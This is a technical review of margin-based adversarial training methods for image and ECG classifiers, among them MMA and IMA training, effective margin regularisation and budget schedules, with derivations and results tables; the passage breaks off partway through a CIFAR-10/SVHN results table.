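Deep Defense improved robustness without lowering clean accuracy, and on ImageNet it increased DeepFool distances by about half. However, the adversarial training in the table used examples made in advance, which is much weaker than training on examples made afresh against the current network. The Carlini–Wagner attack usually finds shorter changes than DeepFool, but here it found longer ones, averaging 0.47 and 0.50 for the two Deep Defense networks, so it adds little as a check on the DeepFool results.

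### The nearest images or all of them?

An SVM's boundary depends only on the nearest training points, while Deep Defense takes every image into account. This difference matters because, as *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) showed, maximising the average signed distance for a linear classifier with two classes of equal size puts the boundary at right angles to the line between the class centres, regardless of the classes' shapes.

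In one of their examples, each class fills a tall, thin strip. One strip lies near x₁ = −1, with x₂ between −4 and 2, and the other near x₁ = 1, with x₂ between −2 and 4. The vertical line x₁ = 0 separates them with a margin of about 1. The centres are (−1, −1) and (1, 1), so the average rule gives a diagonal boundary, x₁ + x₂ = 0, which misclassifies about a sixth of the points.

Their new method, adversarial margin maximisation, penalises a correctly classified image only if it has the shortest DeepFool distance in its class within the batch and is also among the nearest 20% of the whole batch. With a linear penalty, weight decay and the whole training set in one batch, this reduces to an SVM for a linear classifier that separates the data. Yan and colleagues compared the options on a fully connected MNIST network:

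| Images penalised | Penalty function | Error on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.79% |
| All | Linear | 2.26% |
| All | Exponential | 0.94% |
| Nearest | Linear | 1.28% |
| Nearest | Exponential | 0.90% |

Either change, selecting the nearest images or using the exponential, removed most of the harm done by the linear average.

Yan and colleagues used the same network to test the effect of treating the denominator as constant. When they blocked derivatives through the gradients, as Elsayed and colleagues had done, the error rose from 0.90% to 1.46%. This conflicts with the finding of Elsayed and colleagues that the shortcut makes little difference, although the two studies used different networks and penalties. With the full calculation, each pass through the data took 6 to 14 times as long as ordinary training and used 2 to 4 times the memory.

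On a 20-layer CIFAR-10 network, the method lowered error from 8.20% to 7.62% and raised the average DeepFool distance from 0.10 to 0.22. Yan and colleagues aimed mainly to improve clean accuracy, and they measured the margin only with DeepFool, which they had also used in training.

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019) favours maximising the average margin over the minimum, because it considers the average a better indicator of robustness. It reports that increasing the minimum margin can reduce the average, and that a penalty based on the average improved robustness in all six models tested. Neither quantity determines robust accuracy, which depends on how many images have margins above the perturbation budget. At a budget of 0.5, two images with margins of 0.1 and 1.9 give a robust accuracy of 50%, while two with margins of 0.6 give 100% despite a lower average. A pair with margins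 of 0.2 and 0.6 also gives 50%, although its minimum is higher than the first pair's.

### Effective margin regularisation

Liu and Chan (2022), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness From The Perspective of Effective Margin Regularization*, started from the rescaling problem. Their "effective margin" is the linearised margin in the ℓ2 norm, but their loss does not contain this ratio. It is

L(x, y) + λ Σ_j ‖∇ₓf_j(x)‖₂².

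The sum is the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, which Sokolić et al. and Jakubovitz and Giryes had already used as a penalty. Liu and Chan measured whether the penalty increased the ratio.

The table gives their results for networks trained with and without attacks. PGD had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The margins are averages over correctly classified test images.

| Training | MNIST: clean, PGD | Effective margin | CIFAR-10: clean, PGD | Effective margin |
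|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4%, 24.4% | 1.12 | 82.1%, 0.7% | 0.30 |
| Penalty alone | 97.5%, 87.6% | 2.24 | 69.8%, 16.4% | 0.70 |
| Adversarial training | 98.7%, 92.6% | 2.34 | 60.3%, 32.5% | 1.09 |
| Both | 98.7%, 92.8% | 2.42 | 62.8%, 33.4% | 1.08 |

On MNIST, the penalty alone came close to adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it gave only half the robustness and lowered clean accuracy by 12 points. The average margin can also be misleading. One MNIST network, trained with a different large-margin loss and very strong weight decay, had an effective margin of 3.21, higher than any in the table, but classified only 17.8% of unaltered images correctly.

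For larger networks, Liu and Chan penalised the gradient of a single weighted average of the logits, which needs only one extra backward pass. In a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, adding this penalty to adversarial training raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 50.3% to 52.2%, but lowered clean accuracy from 87.4% to 85.7%. Ross and Doshi-Velez's loss-gradient penalty reached only 50.4% robust accuracy. Adding Liu and Chan's penalty to TRADES raised robust accuracy from 52.2% to 52.7%. Each training update took about a quarter to a third longer.

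These gains under AutoAttack are better evidence than exists for most margin losses, but larger margins may not explain them. The weights in the average came from a softmax of the logits divided by a temperature, which was 40 in the adversarial training run. At that temperature, even if two logits differ by 10, the larger gets only 1.28 times the weight of the smaller, so the penalty acts on something close to the plain average of the logits. A network can make this average constant without changing any prediction or margin, as it can with the sum that Seck and colleagues used.

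### A noise-to-signal penalty for heart recordings

Ma and Liang developed a related ratio for electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Ma and Liang (2020), in *Improve robustness of DNN for ECG signal classification*, compared the most that an attacker could change the true class's logit with the size of that logit. To first order, with an ℓ∞ budget ε, this noise-to-signal ratio is at most

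R = ε‖∇ₓf_y(x)‖₁ / |f_y(x)|.

They set ε to 1 and added β log(1 + R) to the loss for correctly classified signals. The rest of the loss pushes the true class's logit towards 1 and the other logits towards 0, and penalises logit margins below 1.

With ε = 1, the inverse of R resembles a linearised margin, and it too stays the same when the logits are rescaled. But it estimates the distance to where the true class's logit becomes zero, which need not be a decision boundary. The two estimates agree if the rival's logit and gradient are both zero. Suppose the true logit is 1 with gradient (1, 0) and the rival's is 0 with gradient (−3, 0). Then 1/R is 1, but the rival's logit rises as the true logit falls, so the linearised margin is only 1/4. If the rival's gradient is instead (0.5, 0), both logits fall and the linearised margin is 2. The targets of 1 and 0 control the logits' values on the training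 data but not the rivals' gradients.

*A Regularization Method to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks for ECG Signal Classification* (Ma and Liang, 2021) is the fuller study. It used two datasets, MIT-BIH, which contains single heartbeats in five classes, and CPSC2018, which contains longer recordings in nine. The table gives results for convolutional networks under 100-step PGD, on signals scaled to a maximum size of 1.

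| Training | MIT-BIH: clean | MIT-BIH: budget 0.1 | CPSC2018: clean | CPSC2018: budget 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 79.6% | 0.4% |
| Jacobian penalty | 88.5% | 50.1% | 82.2% | 67.3% |
| Adversarial training | 91.2% | 64.7% | 82.7% | 63.6% |
| Noise-to-signal penalty | 93.3% | 72.4% | 83.3% | 67.3% |

The penalty did best on MIT-BIH and tied with the Jacobian penalty on CPSC2018, but its results were sensitive to the weight β. For a fully connected MIT-BIH network, validation accuracy at a budget of 0.1 varied between 40% and 73% as β rose from 0.1 to 0.9, with no clear trend. Ma and Liang tuned all three defences, but these swings suggest that luck affected the choice of β.

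Their 2020 tests also suggest gradient masking. At a budget of 0.1, the fully connected network kept 61% accuracy under 100-step PGD but only about 51% under the gradient-free SPSA attack. The SPSA test used fewer signals, which may explain part of the gap, but the PGD figures probably overstate the network's robustness.

### How far off can the estimate be?

Any one-step method can overestimate or underestimate the margin because it relies on the slope at the image. Suppose an image has a logit margin of 1, which falls with a slope of 1 for the first 0.01 of distance and a slope of 100 after that. The linearised margin is 1, but the true margin is about 0.02. With a target of γ = 0.5, the large-margin loss would be zero, so training would not try to enlarge this image's margin. If the slope is instead 50 for the first 0.01 and 1 after that, the linearised margin is 0.02 and the true margin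 is 0.51, so training would try to enlarge a margin that already exceeds the target.

First-order estimates of the distance to the decision boundary can be too small or too large. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they were much too small unless the boundary was closer than 0.01. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) compared them with DeepFool distances and also found them accurate only for very small margins, but it found both underestimates and overestimates. In one group of ten models, every model's average estimate was too large. Overestimates are the more serious problem for a defence, and a loss that rewards a low slope at the image itself may make them more likely.

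*Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) used networks' average margins to predict their accuracy on new, unaltered data. Ordinary input margins predicted this accuracy less well when measured with DeepFool than with the first-order formula, even though DeepFool measures the distance more accurately.

The developers of these methods answered the objection differently. Elsayed and colleagues accepted the approximation because the exact distance is intractable, and relied on their experimental results. Ma and Liang assumed that a small change to a signal switches few ReLU units on or off, so the slope stays nearly the same. Liu and Chan described the effective margin as the actual distance to the boundary, which is true only if the linear piece around the image extends that far. However, they also combined their penalty with adversarial training, which tests the network away from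 the image.

Yan and colleagues criticised one-step estimates as too rough and let DeepFool recompute the slope up to six times, which was enough to fool their networks on nearly all training images. As with any successful attack, the resulting distance is only an upper limit on the margin. Keeping the first-order direction and searching along it for the actual boundary takes less computation. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* found this search much more accurate than the formula alone.

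## How does max-margin adversarial training set a perturbation size for each example?

Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training looks for the point on the decision boundary nearest each training image and trains the network on the point it finds. The distance to that point becomes the image's perturbation budget, so images farther from the boundary get larger budgets. Ding and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020. They also used the same mathematics to analyse how standard adversarial training, which gives every image the same budget, affects margins.

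### The objective

Let S⁺ be the training images that the network classifies correctly and S⁻ the ones it gets wrong. MMA training aims to minimise

Σ over S⁺ of max(0, d_max − d(x, y)) + β Σ over S⁻ of L(x, y),

where d is the margin, L is the cross-entropy loss, and β balances the two sums. The first sum is a hinge of the same form as Elsayed and colleagues' large-margin loss, but it uses the margin itself in place of a one-step estimate. An image with a margin above d_max adds nothing, so training does not keep enlarging margins that are already large.

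MMA uses the ordinary loss for misclassified images because their margin is zero and a small change in the weights usually doesn't increase it.

### Differentiating a distance

To enlarge a margin by gradient steps, training needs its derivative with respect to the weights. The margin has no formula to differentiate, because it is the answer to a search. It is the length of δ*, the shortest change for which

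ℓ(x + δ) ≥ 0,

where ℓ is the highest logit of any wrong class minus the true class's logit. Changing the weights moves the boundary, which also changes δ*. Yan and colleagues handled this by differentiating through every step of DeepFool. Ding and colleagues proved that training can avoid most of that work. For the ℓ2 norm, the argument has three steps:

1. The point x + δ* lies on the boundary, so ℓ is zero there. After a small change in the weights, the new nearest point also has ℓ = 0. The change in ℓ caused by the weights and the change caused by moving the point must therefore cancel.
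2. The shortest path to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle, since otherwise sliding along the boundary would shorten the path. So δ* points in the direction of ∇ₓℓ, the gradient of ℓ with respect to the input.
3. Only movement along δ* changes its length to first order. By the second step, this is movement along ∇ₓℓ, and the first step gives its size.

The result, with both gradients taken at x + δ*, is

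∇_θ d = −∇_θ ℓ / ‖∇ₓℓ‖₂.

The derivative of the margin with respect to the weights is a negative multiple of the derivative of the loss at the boundary point. A small weight update that lowers the loss there therefore increases the margin, and training can treat δ* as a constant when computing that update. The proof assumes that the nearest boundary point is unique and that the loss and the norm are smooth near it.

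For example, suppose a classifier has one input value and its logit is wx + b, with w = 1 and b = 0, and suppose positive logits are correct for the input x = 2. The decision boundary is at x = 0, so the margin is 2. With ℓ = −(wx + b), the derivative of ℓ with respect to b is −1 and its derivative with respect to x has absolute value 1, so the formula predicts that the margin grows by 1 for each unit added to b. Raising b to 0.1 moves the boundary to x = −0.1 and increases the margin to 2.1, which matches the prediction.

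The derivative of ℓ with respect to w is −x, which is zero at the boundary, so training there does not change w. By contrast, a loss-gradient penalty and the shortcut used by Elsayed and colleagues both increased w without moving the boundary. Because ℓ is zero at the boundary, a network cannot lower it there simply by scaling its logits.

### Using the cross-entropy loss

MMA training uses cross-entropy at the boundary point instead of ℓ. The two are connected by a smooth version of ℓ,

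s(x) = log Σ_{j ≠ y} exp(f_j(x)) − f_y(x),

which takes account of all the wrong classes and not just the highest. Cross-entropy equals log(1 + exp(s)), so its gradient always points in the same direction as the gradient of s.

The smooth version, s, reaches zero when the true class has a probability of one half. With two classes, this is the decision boundary, but with ten, the network may still be right there because the other half of the probability can be divided among nine classes. The distance to s = 0 is therefore a lower bound on the margin, and increasing it raises the minimum distance to the decision boundary.

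Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, objected that the expression Ding and colleagues derived does not cover the ℓ∞ norm, which is not smooth. Most of the tests use this norm. Xu and colleagues proved a version that covers it, in which the ℓ1 norm of ∇ₓℓ replaces its Euclidean length. This version supports MMA's use of boundary points for ℓ∞ attacks.

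They also object that MMA treats the divisor ‖∇ₓℓ‖ as a constant. Suppose ℓ rises with a slope of 1 at one image's boundary and a slope of 10 at another's. Lowering ℓ by 0.1 at both points moves the first boundary by 0.1 and the second by only 0.01. MMA ignores this difference, so although its update has the right direction for each image separately, it doesn't weight the images in a batch in the way that would increase their average margin fastest.

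### The algorithm

MMA keeps a list with one length for each training image, and every length starts at a small minimum. For each batch, training proceeds as follows:

1. Classify the images and separate the correct ones from the wrong ones.
2. Run PGD on each correct image, with the image's stored length as the budget.
3. If PGD fools the network, search between the image and the PGD result for the point where ℓ crosses zero. If PGD fails, search farther along the same direction, up to a maximum length.
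4. Store the distance to the crossing as the image's new length.
5. If this distance is below d_max, include the crossing point in the training loss.
6. Update the weights.

The search in step 3 is bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval. Suppose an image has a stored length of 6/255 and PGD succeeds at that distance. The program then tests points in the same direction. If the network classifies the image correctly at 3/255 but misclassifies it at 4.5/255, the crossing lies between those distances. Ten halvings would locate it to within about 0.006/255. Each trial takes one forward pass and no backpropagation, so it takes less computation than a PGD step.

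PGD searches for the highest loss within its perturbation budget, and the direction of the highest loss at 32/255 may not lead to the nearest boundary. Starting from the stored length should reduce this mismatch because it keeps the budget close to the image's last estimated margin. The distance to the crossing is still only an upper limit on the true margin, and Ma and Liang later argued that MMA overestimates margins.

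A simpler way to set a budget for each example is to increase it until the attack succeeds. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) did this for attacks measured by how far they move brightness across an image. Its training attack starts at a minimum budget and multiplies it by a constant factor until the network misclassifies the example or the budget reaches a maximum. The aim was to avoid a "robustness cliff", a sharp fall in accuracy when an attacker's budget is slightly larger than the one used in training.

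### Why MMA also trains on clean images

The objective contains no ordinary loss for correctly classified images. Ding and colleagues found that networks trained this way had a very flat loss around the images, which made it harder for PGD to reach the boundary, so training used poor estimates of δ*. The loss is probably flat because the objective acts only at boundary points, where two classes tie for the highest score, and has no term that increases the network's confidence at the image itself.

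They therefore combined two losses:

The loss in max-margin adversarial training gives a weight of ⅓ to the cross-entropy on all clean images and ⅔ to a second cross-entropy term. The second term uses boundary points for correctly classified images and the images themselves for misclassified ones.

An image with a margin below d_max contributes one third of its clean loss and two thirds of its loss at the boundary. An image with a larger margin contributes only one third of its clean loss, and a misclassified image contributes its full clean loss.

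The clean term made the networks' robustness easier to measure. Without it, a network with d_max at 32/255 had 53.7% accuracy under white-box PGD at 8/255, but only 46.3% when Ding and colleagues added examples transferred from other networks. White-box PGD had missed adversarial examples that attacks with less access to the network could find, which is a sign of gradient masking. With the clean term, the gap shrank from 7.4 to 3.0 points. Average accuracy across all the budgets they tested also rose slightly, from 28.4% to 29.4%.

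The remedy reintroduces some dependence on the scale of the logits, since a network can lower its clean loss on correctly classified images by scaling up the logits. It also leaves a gap of 3 points, so the white-box figures still overstate these networks' robustness.

### What a fixed budget does to the margin

Standard adversarial training lowers the highest loss within a fixed budget ε. Ding and colleagues asked when this also enlarges the margin. Let ρ be the highest value of ℓ within the budget before an update, and let d_ρ be the distance from the image to the nearest point where ℓ is at least ρ. Before the update, d_ρ is at most ε.

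Suppose the update succeeds, so that the highest ℓ within the budget is now below ρ. No point within ε reaches ρ any longer, and d_ρ must have grown beyond ε. The effect on the margin depends on how the budget compares with it:

- If ε equals the margin, then ρ is zero and d_ρ is the margin, so the margin grows.
- If ε is smaller than the margin, then ρ is negative. Any point with ℓ ≥ 0 also has ℓ ≥ ρ, so d_ρ cannot exceed the margin. The update raises a lower bound on the margin.
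- If ε is larger than the margin, then ρ is normally positive, and a point must have passed the error threshold to reach it. Now d_ρ is at least as large as the margin, and the update raises an upper bound.

Raising a bound does not always raise the margin, as a one-dimensional example shows. Let ℓ = r − 1 at a distance r from an image, so the margin is 1. For each of three budgets, the table gives one possible update that lowers the training loss.

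| Budget | Highest ℓ within the budget | Distance d_ρ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 → −0.75 | 0.5 → 0.63 | 1 → 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 → −0.2 | 1 → 1.25 | 1 → 1.25 |
| 2 | 1 → 0.6 | 2 → 3 | 1 → 0.5 |

In the first row, the new loss stays low up to a distance of 0.6, then climbs steeply to zero at 0.7. The margin shrinks but cannot fall below the budget of 0.5. In the last row, the new loss reaches zero at 0.5, then rises slowly, reaching 1 only at a distance of 3. Training has reduced the loss at a distant point but moved the boundary closer to the image, and the theorem sets no lower limit on the margin in this case.

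These updates are possible but not inevitable, because lowering the loss at one distance will often lower it at others too. Xu and colleagues measured how often the boundary moved towards an image in practice. They took two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks, one from ordinary and one from adversarial training, and computed the effect of a single adversarial training step at 8/255 on a batch of images. Among correctly classified images with margins below 8/255, the step moved the boundary closer for 28.8% of images in the ordinarily trained network and 29.4% in the adversarially trained one.

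All these images had budgets larger than their margins, so the result is consistent with the theorem. The fixed budget may not have caused the result for every image, because an update that helps one image can also harm another. MMA also averages over a batch, so it can have the same problem.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Ding and colleagues compared MMA with PGD training at fixed budgets and with a version of PGD training that raises the budget steadily to a target during training. An image counted as robust only if it resisted both white-box PGD and transferred attacks. The last column averages the accuracy on clean images and the accuracies at eight ℓ∞ budgets from 4/255 to 32/255.

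| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 85.1% | 46.5% | 12.3% | 27.3% |
| PGD, ε = 16/255 | 68.9% | 46.1% | 22.7% | 28.3% |
| PGD, ε = 24/255 | 10.9% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| PGD, rising to 8/255 | 85.6% | 46.2% | 12.2% | 27.2% |
| PGD, rising to 16/255 | 70.7% | 47.0% | 21.7% | 28.4% |
| PGD, rising to 24/255 | 58.4% | 41.1% | 23.8% | 26.5% |
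| MMA, d_max = 12/255 | 88.6% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 26.9% |
| MMA, d_max = 20/255 | 86.6% | 46.9% | 16.6% | 28.9% |
| MMA, d_max = 32/255 | 84.4% | 47.2% | 18.9% | 29.4% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 52.9% | 18.2% | 30.5% |

Against attacks of size 8/255, MMA with d_max at 32/255 was only 0.7 points more accurate than PGD training at 8/255, and its clean accuracy was 0.8 points lower. Its lead over the same PGD model grew to 6.6 points against attacks of size 16/255. PGD training at 16/255 did better than MMA against these larger attacks, but its clean accuracy was 16 points lower than that of PGD training at 8/255.

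MMA was also much less sensitive to its main setting, d_max, than fixed-budget training was to its budget. Raising d_max from 12/255 to 32/255 lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points, whereas raising the fixed budget from 8/255 to 24/255 reduced the network's accuracy to chance. A fixed budget requires the network to withstand changes of that size on every image, while d_max only limits how far MMA tries to enlarge each image's margin.

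TRADES, another form of adversarial training, had similar clean accuracy to MMA, and its accuracy under attack was 5.7 points higher at 8/255. The comparison favoured TRADES because its network was larger. However, when Xu and colleagues retrained several defences on one architecture, accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 44.0% for MMA, 53.2% for standard adversarial training and 54.3% for TRADES. MMA's small lead over PGD training in the original tests therefore gives little reason to prefer it at this commonly used perturbation size.

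MMA training's effect on small margins is clearer. In an ℓ2 experiment, Ding and colleagues estimated that 37.8% of training images had margins under 0.05 after PGD training, compared with 20.4% after MMA training. Both figures include images that the network still misclassified, because of how the margin is defined. The result fits the theorem, since training with a fixed budget much larger than an image's margin may never enlarge that margin. The size of the difference presumably depends on the budget chosen for PGD.

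### Raising the budget gradually

Early in training, most margins are close to zero, so almost any useful budget exceeds them, and Ding and colleagues' theorem guarantees only a higher upper bound on the margin. Starting with a small budget keeps it closer to the margins, and training can raise the budget as the margins grow. This change alone raised clean accuracy from 10.9% to 58.4% at a budget of 24/255, but it made almost no difference at 8/255.

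Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, explained the collapse by proving that when the budget is large enough, a linear classifier's best weights are all zero, so it ignores the input. For example, suppose a classifier has a single weight and no constant, and its input is 1. With a budget of 0.6, the attacker can move the input to 0.4, where a weight of the right sign still gives the right answer. With a budget of 1.2, the attacker can move it to −0.2, so every nonzero weight gives a wrong answer somewhere within the budget, and the worst-case loss is lowest when the weight is zero.

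The proof does not extend to deep networks, but Liu and colleagues saw similar behaviour in experiments. During the first 2,000 updates on CIFAR-10, larger budgets gave smaller weight gradients, and the networks stayed near their random starting points. In narrow networks with large budgets, every ReLU unit in a layer sometimes output zero for every training image. Such a layer passes no information forward and no gradients back, so the network gives the same answer for every image and cannot recover.

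This account is compatible with Ding and colleagues' theorem, and a small initial budget helps with both problems. Liu and colleagues tested schedules that raised the budget from zero, linearly or along a cosine curve, and then held it at the target. For an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the linear schedule raised accuracy under the strongest attack they used from 42.7% to 44.3% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. For a VGG network, an older design without skip connections, the linear schedule raised clean accuracy from 71.8% to 76.4% but robust accuracy by only 0.3 points.

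Gradually increasing the perturbation budget does not always work. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) did so successfully on MNIST, adding 0.01 to the budget in each pass through the data and stopping when the training loss suddenly jumped. On CIFAR-10, however, several linear and exponential schedules led to either poor robustness or overfitting. Ding and colleagues' linear schedule did prevent a collapse on CIFAR-10, so success seems to depend on the details of training.

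The benefits can be much larger when training starts from a pretrained network that isn't robust. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) adapted six such networks to five image datasets. With a fixed perturbation size of 4/255, the networks were slow to start learning the new task. Validation accuracy passed 5% at about epoch 10 on a dataset of varied objects, but only after epoch 30 on a dataset of similar-looking aircraft. Networks that started learning later tended to perform worse at the end of training.

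Their schedule keeps the budget at zero for the early epochs, raises it linearly, then holds it at the target for the final epochs. The table shows results at 4/255 for one of the networks, a Swin transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Image collection | Fixed budget | Scheduled budget |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 7.7%, 4.8% | 73.8%, 32.0% |
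| Cars | 60.2%, 29.7% | 84.7%, 43.2% |
| Birds | 72.3%, 41.9% | 82.3%, 41.6% |
| Dogs | 61.9%, 26.9% | 72.7%, 24.3% |

The schedule made training work on aircraft, where a fixed budget had failed, and greatly improved results on cars. On birds and dogs, where a fixed budget already worked fairly well, it raised clean accuracy but slightly lowered robust accuracy at the target budget. Ngnawé and colleagues also averaged accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target, and the schedule raised this average on all four collections. In their review of earlier work on training from scratch, they report that gradually increasing the budget gave limited gains in residual networks but improved both clean and robust accuracy in vision transformers.

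MMA sets a separate perturbation size for each image, while a schedule changes one size shared by all images. *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (2024) combines the two approaches. It raises a shared upper limit on perturbation size during training and runs PGD at that limit. It then chooses a point between each clean image and its attacked version to control how far the training example crosses the decision boundary.

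## How does increasing-margin adversarial training work, and how good are its results?

Increasing-margin adversarial (IMA) training also gives each image its own perturbation size, which starts close to zero and grows by at most one small step in each pass through the training data. Ma and Liang (2020), in *Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, developed the method with medical images in mind, where losing accuracy on ordinary scans may be unacceptable. On CIFAR-10, IMA kept more clean accuracy than MMA and was slightly more robust to small attacks. Much of this difference arose because Ma and Liang gave every method the same upper limit on perturbation size. MMA was more robust to larger attacks.

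### Where should a training example lie?

IMA is based on the hypothesis that an adversarial example is most useful for training when it is just about to cross the decision boundary. Changing the image less than this has little effect on the network, while changing it more can move it into a region that really belongs to another class, even though training still gives it the original label.

Suppose the images of one class lie near 0 on a line and those of another lie near 1, with the true boundary at 0.5. Adversarial training with a fixed budget of 0.7 moves an image from 0 to 0.7 and another from 1 to 0.3, and trains the network to give each its original label. Both labels are wrong because the images have crossed the boundary, and learning them can lower accuracy on new clean images. A budget of 0.5 would move both images only as far as the boundary. In real data, the distance to the boundary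 differs from image to image, so no single budget suits them all.

The true boundary here is the one an ideal classifier would draw with unlimited data. Training can use only the current network's boundary, so IMA perturbs each image just far enough to reach that boundary, and perturbs it further as the boundary moves away.

### One pass through the data

IMA stores an estimated margin for each training image. On CIFAR-10, every estimate starts at 0.03 in the ℓ2 norm, and 0.03 is also the step by which it can grow. For each image, the program does the following:

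1. Classify the clean image and compute its loss. If the network gets the image wrong, train on this loss alone.
2. If the network is right, run up to 20 PGD steps with the estimate as the budget. Each step is a fifth of the estimate long. Stop as soon as the network makes a mistake.
3. If PGD succeeds, use bisection to find the boundary between the last correct point and the first wrong one. The point this gives is the training example. If PGD fails, use its final point instead.
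4. Average the losses on the clean image and the training example, and update the weights.
5. If the network classified both correctly, add one step to the estimate. Otherwise, replace the estimate with the average of its old value and the distance to the training example.
6. Keep the estimate between zero and a cap that the user has chosen.

For example, if an image's estimate is 0.60, each PGD step has length 0.12. Suppose the steps run in a straight line, and the network classifies the image correctly after four steps, at a distance of 0.48, but misclassifies it after the fifth, at 0.60. If bisection then finds the boundary at 0.50, the estimate shrinks to (0.60 + 0.50)/2 = 0.55. If PGD had not crossed the boundary, the estimate would have grown to 0.63.

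Ma and Liang revised the paper several times, including for a 2023 journal version, and did not always state the update rule the same way. The rule above comes from the version they tested with AutoAttack.

The method's pseudocode is slightly ambiguous. Bisection returns the midpoint of the last interval without checking which side of the boundary it is on. If the network still classifies that point correctly, the rule as written raises the estimate to 0.63, even though PGD has just found a boundary at 0.50. If this happened half the time and the boundary stayed still, the estimate would settle on average about 0.06 too high. The effect on training should be small, because the network trains on the point bisection finds, not on a point at the full estimated distance.

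CIFAR-10 training also uses altered copies of the images, such as mirror images, and an estimate from one copy may not suit the next. The program therefore uses a slightly different search, running all 20 PGD steps and then bisecting the line between the clean image and the final point.

### Does MMA overestimate margins?

IMA differs from MMA mainly in what it does when PGD fails at the stored distance. MMA immediately searches farther along the same direction, while IMA adds one step and tries again in the next pass.

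Ma and Liang argue that MMA's longer searches overestimate the margin. For example, a small pocket of another class might lie 0.1 away from an image in one direction, and the main boundary 0.8 away in another. If PGD with a budget of 0.12 misses the pocket, MMA may then find the main boundary and store its distance. The next PGD run then searches for the highest loss within 0.8 and may miss the pocket again. IMA instead raises its budget to 0.15, then to 0.18, so it has several more chances to find the pocket while the budget is small.

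The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Ma and Liang take MMA's clean accuracy, which was well below that of ordinary training, as a sign that MMA overestimates margins. But clean accuracy can also fall because training has correctly enlarged many margins. Ma and Liang accept that IMA overestimates margins too, since no practical attack reliably finds the nearest boundary point.

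They also use "overestimation" for a different problem, in which the estimate exceeds the distance to the true boundary. An earlier version of the paper likens each estimate to the radius of a growing ball around an image. When the balls of two images from different classes meet, a boundary forms between them and both stop growing. On a two-dimensional toy dataset of interlocking crescents, training points fill the space well, and IMA placed the boundary almost midway between the classes. Real images are sparse in thousands of dimensions, so a ball may not meet one from another class and can grow past the true boundary.

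As evidence, Ma and Liang showed that accuracy on clean validation images rose and then slowly fell during IMA training, while training accuracy levelled off. Networks with ordinary training did not show this fall. Ma and Liang concluded that overestimation was the only explanation. However, IMA also makes the network fit many points that ordinary training never uses, which could lower clean accuracy even if every estimate were right.

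### The equilibrium argument

If the estimates can keep growing, something has to stop them. Ma and Liang argue that training reaches an equilibrium in which the boundary no longer moves. Their argument has five steps:

1. IMA moves each correctly classified image to the boundary between its own class, i, and some other class, j.
2. The loss on clean images becomes small early in training, so the argument ignores it.
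3. The training examples from classes i and j have the same distribution along their shared boundary.
4. At each boundary point, class i then contributes a loss of −log p_i and class j contributes −log p_j, where p_i and p_j are the probabilities that the network gives the two classes there. For these losses,

   −log p_i − log p_j ≥ −2 log((p_i + p_j)/2),

   and the two sides are equal only when p_i = p_j.
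5. The two probabilities are equal exactly on the boundary, so the loss is lowest if the boundary stays where it is.

With two classes, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a combined loss of 1.39. If the boundary moved so that the same point had probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the combined loss would rise to 1.83, because the loss for one class would fall by less than the loss for the other would rise.

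The argument depends mainly on the third premise. If three examples from class i and one from class j reach the same point, the combined loss is −3 log p_i − log p_j, which is lowest at p_i = 0.75. Training then pushes the boundary towards class j. Ma and Liang describe the two classes as exerting opposing forces, and they expect the boundary to stop once examples from both sides are equally dense along it.

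That may never happen. Suppose the data lie on a line, with three images of one class at −1 and one image of the other class at 1. Wherever the boundary is between them, IMA moves all four images to it, so the ratio at the boundary is always three to one. The boundary keeps moving towards the single image until the cap stops the three estimates from growing or the loss on the single clean image, which the second premise leaves out, becomes large enough to stop it.

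Ma and Liang leave a rigorous analysis to future work, and the earlier version of their paper describes IMA as a heuristic not derived from any theory. They also note that, at equilibrium, the boundary would not be equally far from the clean images of both classes. Even if the premises held, the argument would show that training can reach equilibrium, but not that the resulting margins are as large as possible.

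### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

For CIFAR-10, Ma and Liang used WRN-28-4, a wide residual network that Ding and colleagues also used for MMA. They trained it normally for 200 epochs and then with IMA for 100. They measured all attacks in the ℓ2 norm because they considered ℓ∞ a poor measure of perturbations with visible structure, so the results cannot be compared with the usual figures for ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255.

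The table gives their results with a cap of 3 for every method. The fixed-budget baseline averages the loss on clean and attacked images, unlike Mądry and colleagues' method, which uses only attacked ones.

| Training | CIFAR-10: clean | PGD at 0.5 | AutoAttack at 0.5 | SVHN: clean | AutoAttack at 0.3 | AutoAttack at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.7% | 28.4% | 0.9% |
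| Fixed budget of 3 | did not converge | – | – | 92.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| TRADES | 67.2% | 53.5% | 53.3% | 86.7% | 55.4% | 14.1% |
| MMA | 82.1% | 64.3% | 63.7% | 86.5% | 70.6% | 35.0% |
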